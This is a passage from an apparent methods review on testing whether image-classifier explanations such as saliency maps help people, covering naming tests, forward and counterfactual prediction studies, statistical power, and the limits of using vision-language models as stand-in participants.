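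A language model can do some of the marking. *VAUQ* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether free-form answers to questions about images meant the same as the reference answers. Researchers who use a model this way in a naming test should compare a sample of its marks with those of human markers, especially for broader categories, where the right mark depends on the purpose of the test.

If participants choose from a list, the wrong options should be hard to rule out, since easy ones can hide differences between methods. Xie and colleagues' procedure is a good model. They grouped labels that often appeared together among the network's top predictions and removed those that were unfamiliar, ambiguous or too specialised. Ten AI researchers then chose the final pairs, which included "ambulance" with "police van" and "harvester" with "tractor". Labels that a network confuses are not always hard for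 people to tell apart, so a small trial with whole photographs and fragments is still worthwhile.

A "cannot tell" option reduces blind guessing, but cautious people will use it more than confident ones. Researchers can address this by asking everyone who chooses it for their best guess and reporting the results with and without those guesses. If the guesses are right more often than answers in the options-only control, people saw something useful that they did not consciously recognise.

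Each person should see each object only once. The explanation and the seven controls make eight conditions, so researchers can prepare eight versions of the test. Every version contains the same photographs, but each photograph appears in a different condition in each version. *Keeping Parts Honest* used 24 such versions to balance its materials.

### How many people and photographs?

Answers from the same person or about the same photograph tend to be alike, as in the 2019 pilot, and the analysis has to allow for this. A suitable model for the probability *p* of a correct answer is

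log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = condition + person + photograph + (photograph × condition).

The person and photograph terms are random effects, so the analysis treats the people and photographs in the study as samples from larger groups. The last term allows an explanation to help more on some photographs than on others. Without it, researchers could mistake an advantage on a few photographs for a general one.

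Items can differ greatly in difficulty. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) studied how language models predicted another model's output. It fitted 720 predictions with a model that included a random effect for each of 60 items, and the standard deviation between items was 2.29 on the scale of the formula above. If an average item has a 50% success rate, items one standard deviation easier or harder have rates of 91% and 9%, respectively.

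Studies with people often don't fully account for repeated participants and photographs. Prabhakaran and colleagues report a one-way analysis of variance, which accounts for neither. *Keeping Parts Honest* accounts for repeated participants by resampling whole participants, with all their answers, to estimate uncertainty. But it doesn't resample the birds, so its intervals don't show how much the results might change with other photographs. With 99 answers per method, the study also had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference, even if every answer were independent.

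To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 74% and 64% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.64 × 0.36) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 332.

Real answers are not independent, so the study has to be larger. Suppose the benefit of a mask varies with a standard deviation of 20 points between photographs and 5 points between people. A study with 64 photographs, 96 people and eight conditions would then have a slightly better than 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each person would see eight photographs in each condition, giving 768 answers per condition. A pilot could replace the two assumed standard deviations with estimates from data.

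Adding participants can't make up for having too few photographs. Under the same assumptions, a study with 20 photographs would have at most about a 60% chance of detecting the difference, however many people took part.

Even with 64 photographs, the study could not show whether the 2-point gap between the explanation and the other model's mask is real. The gap's 95% interval would run from about −5 to +9 points, and detecting a true gap of that size would take more than 7,000 independent answers per condition. A non-significant result would therefore not show that people do equally well with both. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and check whether the interval excludes it. Planted cues make a gap easier to detect because a faithful method should produce a very large one. If people named the object from 76% of one model's masks and 30% of the other's, about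 15 independent answers per condition would be enough to detect the difference.

### Can an AI model do the guessing?

Running eight conditions with people is expensive, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, could complete thousands of trials cheaply. Recent studies have tested something close to this. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), two such models scored masked photographs on how well a classifier had focused on the right object, but they did not name the object themselves. Their scores correlated moderately with people's, at 0.50 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.54 for GPT-4o mini. Both models are now old, and newer ones may agree with people more closely.

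A model's naming rate may not match people's. On the fragmented pictures in *GestaltBench*, GPT-5.5 recognised far fewer items than people did. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared models with 673 people who described their reactions to short videos. The models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other, and their ratings were too low and too close to the middle of the scale. Reactions to videos are more subjective than the names of objects, so that result may not apply to naming.

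A guessing model can also succeed without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied language models that predicted the output of text classifiers. Half the test items were ones the classifier had got wrong, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the class names, the guessing models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually made little difference.

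Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" also let a fake explanation do better than every real method just by revealing which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline, using several guessing models, and testing more of the classifier's mistakes. They tested models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones might use explanations better.

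*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) accounts for prior knowledge by scoring only the gain in the guessing model's accuracy, as Hase and colleagues did with their observers. A naming test with images would need to score the same gain. It would also need unpublished photographs, because a vision-language model may have seen ImageNet pictures during training and could recognise one from a fragment in which a person would recognise nothing.

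Models are most useful for preparing a study. They can flag questions that are answerable from the options alone, suggest foils, find masks whose outlines reveal the object, and grade free-text answers. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the procedure that Poché and colleagues examined, describes language models as an approximation that can motivate studies with people but not replace them, so the final naming rates still have to come from people.

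## Can users who see the explanation predict what the model will do?

Knowing that an object is a kettle doesn't help people predict that a classifier will label it "teapot", because they have to expect the mistake. Predicting the model's output is therefore a closer test of whether they understand the model than naming the object is.

In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual prediction, they predict the output if someone changes the input, for example by covering the spout. Researchers can show the explanation during the test or withhold it. If they withhold it, people first study examples with explanations, then predict the model's output on new pictures without explanations. An explanation that only reveals the label doesn't help them with the new pictures, which avoids the leaks that Hase and colleagues had to adjust for.

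### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

People can often predict a good model without knowing anything about it, by recognising the object and assuming that the model does too. Suppose a test offers two answers, people pick the true label with probability *t*, and the model is wrong on a share *e* of the pictures. If people find those pictures no harder than the rest, their answers match the model's at a rate of

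*t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*.

The second term covers pictures on which both the person and the model are wrong, and so give the same answer. With *t* at 95% and *e* at 10%, the rate is 86%. With *e* at 50%, the rate is 50% for any *t*, so knowing the true label no longer helps. A fair test therefore needs many model errors. It also needs a baseline group that sees no explanations, like the one in the study by Sixt and colleagues.

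### Will the network recognise the cat?

Schuessler and Weiß turned to forward simulation soon after their naming pilot. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half also saw saliency maps for those examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were asked about.

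People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), compared with 50% for random guessing. We can work out the counts from the published percentages if each group had 32 people and the error figures in the paper's conclusion describe the group with maps.

| What the network did | Correct predictions with maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised an animal that was there | 153 of 192 (80%) | 152 of 192 (79%) |
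| Missed an animal that was there | 56 of 128 (44%) | 38 of 128 (30%) |
| Reported an animal that was not there | 63 of 128 (49%) | 57 of 128 (45%) |

By this calculation, 24 of the 25 extra correct answers were for photographs the network got wrong, including 18 for photographs in which it missed an animal. An explanation ought to help in those cases, but only four photographs showed a missed animal, so one or two of them could account for most of the benefit. Even with maps, people did no better than chance on the network's errors.

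The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, more than either group. Participants could have suspected this from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12. Alqaraawi and colleagues acknowledge that they included no photographs in which the network correctly found nothing. Researchers need to balance the model's outputs as well as its errors.

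The maps did change what people paid attention to. When participants who saw maps listed the features they thought the network responded to, 83.9% were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among participants without maps. Those who saw maps also mentioned colour and background less often. But someone who knows that legs matter can't predict from that alone whether the network will still find a horse whose legs are hidden by grass.

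### Learning from explanations and then doing without them

The largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), had 1,150 participants. They saw five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new pictures without explanations. They did this three times, with new pictures each time. Each prediction had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

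One group saw no explanations. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the classifier, to control for the possibility that seeing any map makes people try harder. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last session. Each group had about 30 people.

| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
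| No explanation | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map made without the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The researchers trained the husky-and-wolf model on biased pictures, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The model misclassified half of the examples. People who see a map that highlights the snow can learn a rule that applies to any new photograph, and Grad-CAM raised their accuracy at predicting the model's answers by 21 points. People would do badly in a naming test with the same map, because a patch of snow doesn't show whether the animal is a wolf or a husky.

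Three methods helped significantly over all the sessions with leaves, where most participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. None helped significantly with foxes, where half of the examples were again errors.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which regions of an image the model relied on, but not which properties of those regions it used. If the map marks a fox's ears, the model might be using their length, their colour or the fur inside them. As evidence, they found that methods helped users less when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. That pattern rests on only three datasets, which differ in many other ways. But the same difficulty applies to a minimal explanation, since a cut-out of an ear doesn't identify which property of the ear mattered.

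They also scored each method's fidelity with an automated removal test. Some of the methods that did best on it were among the least useful to people. This doesn't mean that fidelity is harmful, because the automated test depends on the filler and a faithful map can be too complicated to learn from. A prediction test measures fidelity and readability together, so a poor result could mean that the explanations are unfaithful or that they are hard to read.

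Researchers can separate the two by setting the fidelity themselves. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learned to predict how an AI sorted time-series graphs into two classes. The researchers knew which stretch of each graph separated the classes, and gave different groups heatmaps that overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They could then attribute any difference in accuracy between the groups to the correctness of the explanation.

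### What if part of the picture were hidden?

Counterfactual prediction is most directly relevant to minimal explanations, because a minimal explanation is a claim about what the model does when most of a picture is missing. *One Explanation is Not Enough* describes a test of this kind with 100 students. For each of ten photographs, the students saw two copies with different parts covered and chose the one they thought the network would score higher for the original label. Guessing would get five right on average.

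Everyone answered first without an explanation, and the scores were close to random. Then 60 of the students answered again with one of three explanations, 20 people for each. Those who saw a single saliency map averaged 5.3 correct answers when Grad-CAM produced it and 5.4 when I-GOS did, so the maps hardly helped them answer.

The third group averaged 8.6. They saw a graph that started with up to three minimal sufficient regions of the photograph. Arrows led from each region to smaller versions with one square removed. The graph showed the network's confidence for each region and each smaller version. Students could click on either answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it.

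The other 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. Those who saw only the sufficient regions at the top, without the smaller versions of those regions, did significantly worse than those who saw the whole graph. Several minimal explanations side by side were therefore less informative than a graph that also shows what happens when parts of them are removed.

However, the graph nearly contained the answers. It listed the network's confidence for many partly covered copies of the same photograph, and the task was to compare two more. The students still had to work out which entries were relevant, but the result doesn't show that they could predict the network's behavior on a photograph whose graph they hadn't seen.

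In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested how much even an ideal saliency map could help. They recruited 43 people with machine learning experience for two tasks. In the first, participants decided which of two networks was more likely to identify correctly whether a picture contained a bus or a train. In the second, they predicted whether blurring a large rectangle of the picture would change a network's answer.

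One group saw no maps. The other six saw maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle", either during training only or during the test as well. The researchers made the oracle maps using simple rules that pointed to the right answer, rather than taking them from the network. In the blurring task, for example, the oracle maps highlighted the vehicle if the network had found one, and random specks if it had not, to indicate that blurring would make no difference.

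| Maps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Oracle, in training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, in training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

Guessing would score 50% in either task. None of the six groups with maps differed significantly from the group without maps. In the task of choosing the better network, the oracle maps always showed the answer to anyone who understood the rule, but people who had these maps during the test were still wrong a quarter of the time.

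The study can't show that ideal maps are useless, because each group had only about six people. The oracle's 11-point advantage in the last column has a 95% interval from about −5 to +27 points, even if we treat every answer as independent. The study does show that a map can be informative even when people don't quickly grasp its meaning. Maps may also have distracted people from simpler patterns. Of the people without maps, 83.3% noticed that the network never changed its answer when it had initially found no vehicle, compared with only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

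*CoAX* (2026) is a larger study that separates reading an explanation from learning from it. Its 335 participants predicted an AI's decisions with and without the explanation in view, and a separate group never saw an explanation.

Before running such a study, researchers can check whether the explanation's numbers predict the effect of hiding a part. *Keeping Parts Honest* reports this check for classifiers that assign a share of the evidence to each part of a bird. When the researchers painted over a part with the average colour, earlier classifiers still assigned it 75–95% of its original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the picture. Their own classifier, which processes each part separately, assigned it 3%. The rank correlation between a part's stated importance and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers. A user who relied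 on the other classifiers' numbers would make poor counterfactual predictions even if she understood them well.

### Can people tell when the label is wrong?

Users of a classifier often have the more practical question of whether to accept its label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a picture, the network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Most participants also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training pictures with the same label. The network's label was wrong for two-thirds of the pictures in the pool, so someone who always answered "no" would score about 67%.

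| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday ImageNet pictures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the region of a given size that maximises the label's score, so it is closely related to a minimal explanation. It gave no significant benefit on everyday pictures and made people significantly worse at judging dog breeds. The heatmap made without the classifier marked the most prominent object, and people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. Eleven machine learning experts took a similar test and also scored lower with Grad-CAM (68.0%) than with similar pictures (76.7%).

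People can answer correctly on this test without understanding the model. Someone who knows that a bee-eater is not a lorikeet can reject the label "lorikeet" without knowing how the network produced it. The similar pictures probably helped in the same way, by showing people what a lorikeet looks like.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) reduced the influence of such knowledge by hiding the labels. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In the main task, people saw one photograph with four explanations, each for a different class, and had to say which class was correct. For two of the explanation methods, they also had to say which class the model had predicted. Without labels or explanations, people could only guess, and would be right 25% of the time in both cases. The results for Grad-CAM are below.

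| Pictures | Identified the correct class | Identified the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, model right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Birds, model wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet, model right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, model wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the model was right, the questions about its prediction and the correct class had the same answer, and people did about equally well on both. On misclassified birds, people identified the model's prediction twice as often as the correct class, so the heatmaps gave them some information about the model. The heatmaps gave them much less on misclassified ImageNet pictures.

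In another task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions about birds and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. An explanation can therefore convince people without helping them much to detect errors.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding numbers that some of the models use in their decisions. These objections concern models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so they don't affect the Grad-CAM results above.

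### Learning a rule without knowing the category

Hiding the label is harder when people can see the whole object, but *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) tried to do so. The method turns one yes-or-no decision of a vision transformer into a scorecard. It finds recurring regions, such as a bus's windows or its yellow panels, and gives each a few points if it covers enough of the picture. If the total reaches a threshold, the card's answer is "yes".

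Thirty people were tested on three models, which detected prairie chickens, beagles and school buses, but were not told these categories. For each model, they studied a scorecard and six solved examples, then predicted the model's answer on eight new photographs. Half of the right answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50%, and someone who applied the scorecards perfectly would score 87.5%. The participants scored 60.4%, with a 95% interval from 56.1% to 64.7%.

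| Photographs | Number | Model's answer | Participants who said "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden category | 9 | Yes | 79.3% |
| Look-alikes that the model accepts | 3 | Yes | 63.3% |
| Look-alikes that only the scorecard accepts | 3 | No | 70.0% |
| Look-alikes that both reject | 6 | No | 46.7% |
| Other objects of the same kind | 3 | No | 54.4% |

People can work out the category even when its name is left out. Someone might guess from the examples that a model detects beagles, then answer "yes" to every beagle and "no" to everything else. If she did the same for the other two models, she would also score 87.5%. She would be wrong about the three look-alikes that the model accepts, while a perfect user of the card would be wrong about the three that only the card accepts.

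On those six photographs, the guesser would always say "no" and the card user would always say "yes". The participants said "yes" about two-thirds of the time, compared with 46.7% for look-alikes that both the card and the model reject. This suggests they had learned something from the cards, although the look-alikes that the card accepts may simply look more like the target. Overall, the participants' answers matched the card's in 65.4% of cases, slightly more often than they matched the model's.

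The study had no group that saw the solved examples without the scorecard, so it's unclear how much of the ten-point gain over guessing came from the cards. Tredowicz and colleagues found that the cards agree with the model on more than 98% of ordinary pictures, with "yes" and "no" weighted equally. But when they replaced regions of a picture and the model changed its answer, the card's answer rarely changed with it. Someone who had mastered the cards would therefore be good at forward simulation on ordinary pictures but poor at counterfactual prediction.

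### How people read a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer an account of why a map helps people with some predictions and misleads them on others. They propose that people start by expecting the AI to decide as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the one they would have drawn themselves for each possible label, and they shift towards the label whose map is more similar. In symbols, the probability that someone expects label *c* after seeing the map is

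P(*c* | map) = P(*c*) × exp(−λ(1 − s_c)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all the labels offered).

Here P(*c*) is how strongly people expected *c* before seeing the map, s_c is the similarity between the map and the one they would draw for *c*, and λ sets how much the similarity counts.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a photograph shows a kettle, and before seeing the map people are 80% sure that the network labelled it "kettle" rather than "teapot". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the region they would draw for "kettle" and 0.7 to the one for "teapot", and λ is 4. Seeing the map multiplies the odds of "teapot" over "kettle" by exp(4 × (0.7 − 0.3)), or about 5, so the probability of "kettle" falls from 80% to about 45%.

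To test the theory, the researchers used 89 pictures, of which a ResNet-50 had misclassified 59. Participants chose between the true label and one other, so guessing would be right half the time. One group of 41 people saw no saliency maps, and their answers gave P(*c*). They chose the true label 73% of the time, although it was the network's answer for only a third of the pictures. Other people drew the regions they considered important for each label. The researchers then used the theory to predict, from P(*c*) and these drawings, the answers of another 46 people, who saw the network's saliency maps.

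Across the pictures, the predicted and actual rates of agreement with the network had a rank correlation of 0.86. Part of this correlation comes from P(*c*), since people often misjudge the same pictures with a map as without one. But the theory predicted the answers significantly better than P(*c*) alone, so the comparison with people's own drawings improves the prediction.

If the theory is right, a map that covers the areas people would have marked for the true label makes them more confident that the model gave that label, whether or not it did. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often highlight only the main object even when the network is wrong. So when people can easily name the object from a mask, they may expect the model to have answered correctly even when it hasn't. Yang and colleagues did not run a naming test, so this remains a prediction of the theory.

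### The share of errors can decide the result

In Yang's experiment, maps raised people's agreement with the network by about 14 percentage points on its errors and lowered it by about 3 points when it was right. The overall gain was 8 points because two-thirds of the pictures were errors. If the same effects held for a network that is wrong 10% of the time, the maps would reduce agreement by about 1 point:

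0.10 × 14 − 0.90 × 3 = −1.3.

The break-even point is an error rate of about 18%. These figures are uncertain because the 3-point loss is small compared with its margin of error, but they show that the same maps could look helpful in one study and harmful in another with different pictures.

The mix of pictures also affected Nguyen and colleagues' results. In their main comparison on everyday pictures, which included many errors and pictures altered to fool the network, heatmaps made almost no difference to average accuracy. When they left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, people with heatmaps were right about 87–89% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw only the label and confidence. The heatmap made without the classifier also helped, so the gain doesn't require information about the network.

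Researchers should therefore report users' prediction accuracy separately for pictures the model gets right and pictures it gets wrong. Readers can then estimate the explanation's effect for a model with any error rate. They can also see whether users learned to anticipate the model's mistakes or only came to expect mistakes more often.
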